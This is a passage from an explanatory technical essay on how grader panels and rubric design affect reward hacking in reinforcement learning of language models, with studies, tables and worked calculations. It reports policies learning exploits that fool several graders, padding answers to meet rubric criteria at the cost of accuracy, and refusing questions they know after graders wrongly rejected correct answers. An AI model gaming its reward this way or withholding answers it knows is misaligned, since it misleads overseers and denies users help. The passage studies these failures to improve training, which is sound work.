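Hard majority gives the same exploit an advantage of −0.38 in that second group. Under this rule, the policy earns nothing for fooling one or two graders and the full reward for fooling three. Tricks that each work on one grader help only if the policy combines three of them in one response. But a single trick that works on three graders earns the full reward, the same as a good response, the first time the policy tries it. Random scatter softens this threshold, because a response that usually fools two graders will sometimes fool a third.

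Taking the minimum verdict gives no reward to an exploit that fools only some of the graders, but it also gives none to a good response that one harsh grader rejects. The policy learns to avoid any response that even one grader scores low, including correct answers.

The variance penalty ranks these responses in the same order as the mean but gives less reward for fooling the first few graders. Fooling the first grader adds 0.12 and fooling the fifth adds 0.28, so the policy can still build up an exploit one grader at a time.

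No rule in the table ranks the good response above the bad one that fools all five graders. Hard majority gives them equal rewards, and the other three rank the bad response higher. Discarding disputed responses, as RaRE does, wouldn't help, because the graders agree about the bad response.

### How often a panel is wrong together

Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated. By Kohli's formula for effective votes, five graders are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones at the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, and to 2.7 at the 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

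These figures apply to the mean. Hard majority depends on how often at least three of the five graders make the same mistake, and the minimum depends on how often all five do. The average correlation alone doesn't determine either frequency, so the next table also assumes that each response has its own probability of misleading a grader and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution. Each grader misjudges 20% of good responses and 20% of bad ones.

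| Mistake | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority passes a bad response | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| All five pass a bad response | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| Majority rejects a good response | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| At least one of five rejects a good response | 67% | 44% |

When graders' errors are correlated, a majority of five is only slightly more accurate than a single grader, which is wrong 20% of the time. Taking the minimum verdict still passes the fewest bad responses, but over a hundred times as many as it would if errors were independent. Correlation also makes the minimum reject fewer good responses, because the graders more often wrongly reject the same ones.

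Training gives the policy many chances to find a bad response that passes all five graders, so even a 3.7% rate matters. At that rate, a group of eight bad responses would contain at least one that passes 26% of the time, compared with 0.3% if errors were independent. If exactly one passes, the minimum gives it the largest possible advantage, and the policy becomes more likely to write similar responses.

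### A doubt that five graders share

Multiple graders can also reject the same good response. Yue and Vance (2026) studied what policies learn from such mistakes in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always received 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

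Most of the graders were models of about the same size as the policies. They were given the question and the proposed answer, but no reference answer, and estimated the probability that the proposed answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, a Qwen grader accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds, the strictest of which accepted only about 35% of answers. For Llama's answers, the Qwen grader's strictest threshold was 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving that answer a probability of 0.96.

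At this strict setting, four graders accepted 13–45% of the policies' correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 54–92% of those about the capitals of present-day states. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the 270 former-state capitals in a separate test. After training with one of these graders, it replied "I don't know" when asked about 89–98% of those 187, but about 1–6% of the present-day capitals it had known.

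When Yue and Vance prevented Llama from replying "I don't know", it could still name the correct capital for 95% of the questions it had refused.

Strictness alone caused part of the loss, and the rest depended on which answers the graders rejected. Policies trained on an answer key with random rejections abstained about equally often overall, and they refused 19% of the former-state capitals for Qwen and 50% for Llama.

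In the training set of 750 questions, the policy correctly answered only twelve about former-state capitals. To test the influence of those twelve answers, Yue and Vance copied one grader's rejections and changed only the verdicts on them. The table shows the share of questions about known former-state capitals that the trained policies refused to answer, averaged over two runs.

| Correct training answers rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
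|---|---|---|
| None of the twelve | 31% | 15% |
| Four | 85% | 41% |
| Eight | 91% | 81% |
| All twelve | 97% | 76% |

Rejecting as few as four answers made Llama refuse to answer most questions in the category. The pattern also appeared at a more lenient setting, where the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did. At that setting, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve training answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

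These rejections spread because the policy could recognize the category from the question. When one grader accepted a wrong answer, only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions, compared with 67% when a grader rewarded long answers. The policy can use an exploit based on the form of a response on any prompt, so such an exploit can do more damage than one false fact that a grader accepts.

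### Why the majority kept the doubt

The graders tended to reject the same correct answers. When one grader rejected a correct answer on PopQA, the dataset with the capital questions, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. When a grader accepted a correct answer, at least two of the other three rejected it only 17–29% of the time. The graders were so strict that the first figure would still be about 45–64% if their rejections were independent, but the actual overlap is much larger than that.

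The graders also rejected 35–48% of the correct answers that the untrained policies had given in all 32 samples, so the policies' uncertainty doesn't explain the overlap.

Yue and Vance then combined five graders by hard majority, setting their thresholds so that the panel accepted 35% of answers. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it rejected eleven of the twelve answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. After training, Qwen refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to give 95%.

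The true reward is the same reward computed with correct grading and scaled to 100. Llama's fell from 80.7 before training to 67.6 after, and Qwen's hardly changed, going from 65.3 to 65.5.

Voting may still help, because this panel was as strict as the individual graders. A more accurate panel can be more lenient without accepting more wrong answers than a single grader does. Yue and Vance loosened the panel until it accepted as many wrong answers as a single grader set to accept half of all answers. The panel then rejected two and four of the twelve, while single graders at that setting rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance didn't train policies with the looser panel, so its effect on the category is unknown.

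### What unanimity would cost

None of these runs required unanimous approval from several graders, so the drawbacks of the minimum rule have to be inferred. The rule rejects any answer that even one grader rejects, so the policy loses reward for answers that only one grader would reject as well as for those they all would.

Requiring every grader to accept an answer makes the panel strict, even when the graders are lenient. At the threshold of 0.5, four graders wrongly rejected 6%, 13%, 20% and 25% of Llama's correct answers. Under this rule, the four together would wrongly reject at least 25%, and as many as 64% if their mistakes never overlapped.

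The four graders rejected two, five, five and six of the twelve former-state answers when each was set to accept as many answers as the answer key did. If one grader's rejection were enough to reject an answer, they would reject at least six and possibly all twelve. The earlier experiments suggest that Llama could then lose much of the category.

"I don't know" receives a reward of 0.5, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer's reward is higher. With a panel of five, this requires three passes under the mean or hard majority, four under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 (three give only 0.48), and all five under the minimum.

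The closest direct evidence comes from a method that used votes among sampled answers instead of verdicts from graders. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policy and used the most common one as the answer key if at least 20 samples agreed. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this training, Qwen refused 9% of the questions about former-state capitals and Llama refused 11%. When all 32 samples had to agree, the figures rose to 24% and 59%. These results show how requiring unanimity can make a policy refuse questions in a category it knows.

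Random variation between grader calls can also discourage a policy from answering, especially under the minimum. Suppose a grader accepts a correct answer on 90% of calls and never accepts a wrong one, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. Under the mean of five calls, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" if the policy is more than 56% likely to be right. Under the minimum, it must be more than 85% likely to be right, because a correct answer passes all five calls only 59% of the time.

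Yue and Vance randomly rejected between 20% and 70% of correct answers during training, which caused the policy to refuse nearly every question by the end of 17 of 91 runs. If five independent grader calls each pass a correct answer with probability 0.9, taking the minimum of their verdicts would reject 41% of correct answers, which is within that range.

These results qualify the earlier finding that wrongly rejecting good responses is less harmful than wrongly passing bad ones. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the policy could switch to another format that the checker accepted. A factual question usually has only one right answer, so the policy's best alternative was to stop answering. The harm from a false rejection therefore depends on whether the policy has another good response that the grader accepts.

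Yue and Vance did not train policies on open-ended responses. They had graders check answers to harmless requests from ten categories, but the rejections weren't concentrated in any one category, so the task couldn't test the effect. Most rubric tasks also have no reply that guarantees a reward, although a policy might give vague or cautious answers for the same reason. A trainer can look for shared doubts before training by checking which kinds of question get the most rejections among answers the untrained policy gives consistently.

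### Grader failures and gaps in the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how much of a policy's reward comes from criteria that the training grader wrongly passes. It compares two training graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to answer medical or scientific questions.

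Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader now passed but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole reference panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three reference graders reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science. A criterion counts as exploited only if all three reference graders reject it, so the measure leaves out disputed cases and probably understates exploitation.

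The same difference appeared on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 by the last check. Each configuration had only one training run.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the kinds of mistake were similar. In about a third of the cases, the criterion had two requirements and the response met only one. In another fifth, the response covered the right topic without making the specific claim that the criterion required. If graders tend to fail on the same kinds of criterion, even the members of a varied panel may pass the same bad responses. The similarity doesn't prove this, because two graders can make the same kind of mistake on different responses.

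Pooling didn't make the reference panel more accurate than its best member either. The researchers compared its verdicts with human experts' verdicts using macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over passes and fails. On medical questions, unanimous rejection scored 80.5, and the individual graders scored 79.7 to 80.9. On science questions, it scored 80.3, and the individual graders scored 79.4 to 81.3. Experts disagree with one another, which may limit how high any grader can score.

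The study then examined a problem that remains even when graders apply the rubric correctly. The three reference graders compared answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model's answers, once using the rubric and once judging overall quality without it. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 prompts. Of these, the majority preferred the trained policy's answer on 373 with the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 355 without it.

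The rubric favoured the trained policy while the overall judgment favoured the untrained model on 304 of the 432 prompts (70%). The same contradiction appeared on 195 of the 255 prompts (76%) where all three graders agreed in both comparisons.

The rubrics help explain the difference, because about 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain and only 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings made without the rubric rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

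The ratings without the rubric may be biased too. The graders had instructions to score conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which may have favoured the untrained model's shorter answers. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain by a preference for brevity. No human experts compared the two sets of answers.

### Why votes can't repair a missing criterion

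Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question contains only the criterion about bleeding. One response gives the warning, and another gives the same warning but falsely adds that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk. Five perfect graders would pass both responses.

Both responses then have a vote fraction of 1, a lowest verdict of 1 and no disagreement, so they earn the full reward under all four rules. The same is true of any other aggregation rule, because it calculates the reward from the verdicts, which are identical. More votes would only confirm that both responses contain the warning.

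If the rubric also rewarded advice about taking medicines with food, the second response could get a higher reward because of its false claim. To penalize the claim, the trainer would have to add a criterion about false claims or use another source of information about quality.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure that needs no panel to detect when training has stopped helping. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure compares the probabilities the policy assigns to these responses with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of when the reference panel's reward peaked, while the weak grader's reward was still rising near the end of training.

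This measure could help a trainer stop training before a weak grader does more damage. But it can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it uses responses written to satisfy that same rubric.

### Dropping criteria during training

Trainers can also change which criteria count toward the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. The remaining criteria are the same for all responses in a group, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to stop a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from earning a reward every time.

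They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tracked progress with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from the stronger grader peaked after about 240 steps and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

The table shows the stronger grader's average score for the 8-billion-parameter policies between steps 400 and 600, on benchmarks not used in training.

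| Criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| About 60% | 27.7% | not tested |

Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the best score. The medical policies peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half of the criteria dropped. Overoptimization also continued, as the share of medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed but the stronger grader rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2% with half of the criteria dropped.

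The smaller gains are uncertain because almost every configuration had only one run. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. The runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the medical gains at 8 billion parameters but smaller than the science gains at that size.

Unlike collecting more votes, dropout adds noise to the reward. Suppose an exploit earns credit on one criterion with a weight of 5, and a better response earns credit on five criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both responses earn an average of 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the exploit and 1.1 for the better response. Dropout therefore makes the exploit's reward less consistent without changing its average relative to the better response.

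Yang and colleagues present this explanation as an unproven intuition, partly because the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, also depends on which criteria remain.

Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens the effect of dropout. If three criteria reward the same shortcut and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. In the main comparisons, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout under the stronger grader. The 2.8-point gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

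Dropout can be combined with any of the four aggregation rules. Yang and colleagues had the grader check all the criteria in one call, so dropping some saved no compute. With a separate call for each criterion, a trainer could skip the dropped half and collect twice as many votes on the rest using the same compute.

Random dropping can also remove a criterion that matters for safety. With half the criteria dropped, the warning about bleeding would not affect the reward at about half the training steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria but didn't test this. They also measured quality with other rubrics, so their results don't show whether dropout reduces faults that no rubric covers.
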